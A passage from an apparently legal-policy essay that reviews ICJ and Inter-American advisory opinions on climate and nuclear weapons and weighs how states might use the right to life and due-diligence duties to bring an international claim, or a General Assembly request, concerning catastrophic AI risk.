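- **Obligations *erga omnes*.** States owe the customary duty to protect the climate from emissions to all other states, because all have a common interest in shared resources such as the atmosphere. They owe their duties under the climate treaties to all the other parties.

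In the opinion, the judges did not decide whether any particular state had broken the law. They mentioned obligations *erga omnes* only in their reasoning, not in the formal answers on which they voted. They confirmed that the Covenant applies when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad, but did not say when pollution or another danger from its territory would amount to exercising jurisdiction. The disagreement between the European and Inter-American courts over people harmed from abroad therefore continues.

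In May 2026 a group of supporting states, including the Netherlands, Portugal, South Korea and Vanuatu, proposed a follow-up UN General Assembly resolution, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), to give the opinion practical effect. The European Court of Human Rights' climate factsheet cites the ICJ's findings on human rights, but the European Court can still apply its own tests for victim status and jurisdiction.

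### The nuclear and Inter-American opinions

The nuclear weapons opinion of 1996 is a less encouraging precedent. The World Health Organization was the first to ask about the legality of nuclear weapons, but the Court refused to answer because it considered the question outside the organisation's field of work. The General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of such weapons. Its request passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, so the Assembly can ask about a contested technology even when governments disagree.

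The judges found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but they could not decide whether it would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this answer, which passed on the President's casting vote. The right to life added little, because they held that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary.

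In an advisory opinion, the judges of the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations to a conclusion. According to the court, the General Assembly passed a resolution on this finding every year afterwards. But an advisory opinion can establish a duty without giving anyone a court in which to enforce it. The Marshall Islands, for example, could not get a ruling on whether Britain had complied with the duty to negotiate.

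Chile and Colombia requested the Inter-American Court's climate opinion in January 2023, as any member of the Organization of American States may do without a vote by the others. The opinion, dated 29 May 2025, went further than the ICJ's. A majority of the judges held that the ban on irreversible damage to the climate and environment is a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart, even by treaty. Because the judges were divided on this point and the ICJ's opinion has no equivalent, the finding would be a weak basis for a case outside the Americas.

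### Obligations that could support a claim about AI

A government that wanted to sue over catastrophic AI risk would have to choose between several obligations.

| Obligation | States bound | Where another state could complain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to life, European Convention | 46, including the United Kingdom | European Court | Does not bind the United States or China |
| Right to life, Covenant | Most states, including the United States but not China | UN Committee or ICJ, if both states accept the procedure | No ruling by the Committee; no US consent to the ICJ |
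| Duty not to let territory be used to harm other states | All | ICJ, if both states consent | Untested for AI |
| Duty to prevent the development of biological weapons | Parties to the 1972 convention, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom | UN Security Council | Permanent members can veto action |

Under *Corfu Channel* (1949), a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In that case, the ICJ held Albania responsible for not warning British warships about mines in its waters. The duty is not limited to the environment, so it suits AI better than most of the climate opinion does. If AI developers in a state have publicly warned of a catastrophe, its government could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger, but it could deny that any unlawful act was under way.

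It is also uncertain whether every state could enforce these duties. Most of the climate opinion's reasoning on obligations *erga omnes* concerns the atmosphere and other shared resources, which do not include AI. The argument is stronger for the right to life, because *Barcelona Traction* refers to basic human rights as a source of such obligations, and the UN Human Rights Committee considers that every party to the Covenant has a legal interest in the others' compliance. A state directly threatened by a foreign developer could avoid the question by suing to protect its own population.

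The hardest objection concerns timing. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the ICJ held that a state must act as soon as it learns of a serious risk of genocide, but that it breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If judges applied that rule to AI, a claim would succeed only after the catastrophe. The climate opinion makes it easier to argue that failing to take precautions is itself a breach, but it concerned a danger that had already caused great harm.

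A claimant would do better to complain about procedure, because a government that never assesses a serious danger is immediately in breach of any duty to assess it, whether or not the catastrophe happens. The climate opinion lists failure to carry out an environmental impact assessment as an example of a wrongful act. No treaty in force clearly requires an equivalent assessment for advanced AI, so the claimant would have to derive that duty from the right to life or the general duty of due diligence.

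Even a government with standing and a suitable court would need evidence. Companies or the respondent's security services may hold the most important test results, and the ICJ has little power to make a state disclose them. Urgent measures would also be difficult to obtain. Unlike the Dutch opponents of cruise missiles, a state does not have to show that a danger is specific to one person, but it must show a real and imminent risk that irreparable harm will occur before the Court's final decision.

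Some states may be willing to bring such a claim. The Marshall Islands sued the United States while depending on it for defence and financial support, and The Gambia sued over crimes in a country thousands of kilometres away. But both relied on existing treaty duties, to disarm and to prevent genocide respectively. A government is less likely to risk its relations with the United States or China over a duty that no court has yet recognised.

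### What the General Assembly could ask about AI

No state is known to have proposed asking the ICJ for an opinion on AI, although governments sometimes discuss a draft privately before they announce it. The General Assembly has already negotiated its first general resolution on AI. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador, hoped those negotiations would be a model for later talks, including on peace and security (UN News, 2024). The Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (United Nations, 2025) summarises governments' views on military uses.

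The Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Cases of Practice* (2024) describes the climate request as an effort to address "a systemic global challenge" with implications for peace and security. Supporters of an AI request could describe theirs the same way. They might ask:

1. What obligations do states have under international law, including the right to life, to assess and reduce the risk that AI systems developed under their jurisdiction cause deaths on a very large scale?
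2. Do those obligations protect people in other countries?
3. What are the legal consequences if a state fails to take the necessary measures before harm occurs, and which states may invoke them?

With this wording, the judges would answer a question of law and would not have to predict a catastrophe. They could say what a state must do when experts disagree, just as they could describe the duty of due diligence without calculating each country's emissions. The question about people abroad is the riskiest because a narrow answer would give governments another authority to cite against foreign claimants, although a favourable one would weaken the reasoning in *Duarte Agostinho*.

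The judges could also answer that little existing law addresses AI. In the climate case they could draw on three climate treaties, decades of negotiations and reports that the participants generally accepted as the best available science. They would have much less of this material for a request about AI. The Assembly decided in August 2025 to create an independent scientific panel on AI, whose reports could provide some of the missing evidence. Supporters of a request might wait for those reports, but waiting is dangerous if the risk is growing quickly.

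The International Court of Justice took almost 28 months to answer the General Assembly's request for an opinion on climate change, but in 2004 it gave its opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory about seven months after the Assembly asked for it. A government that could not win enough votes in the Assembly might still be able to start sooner in the Americas, where Chile or Colombia could put similar questions to the Inter-American Court on its own.
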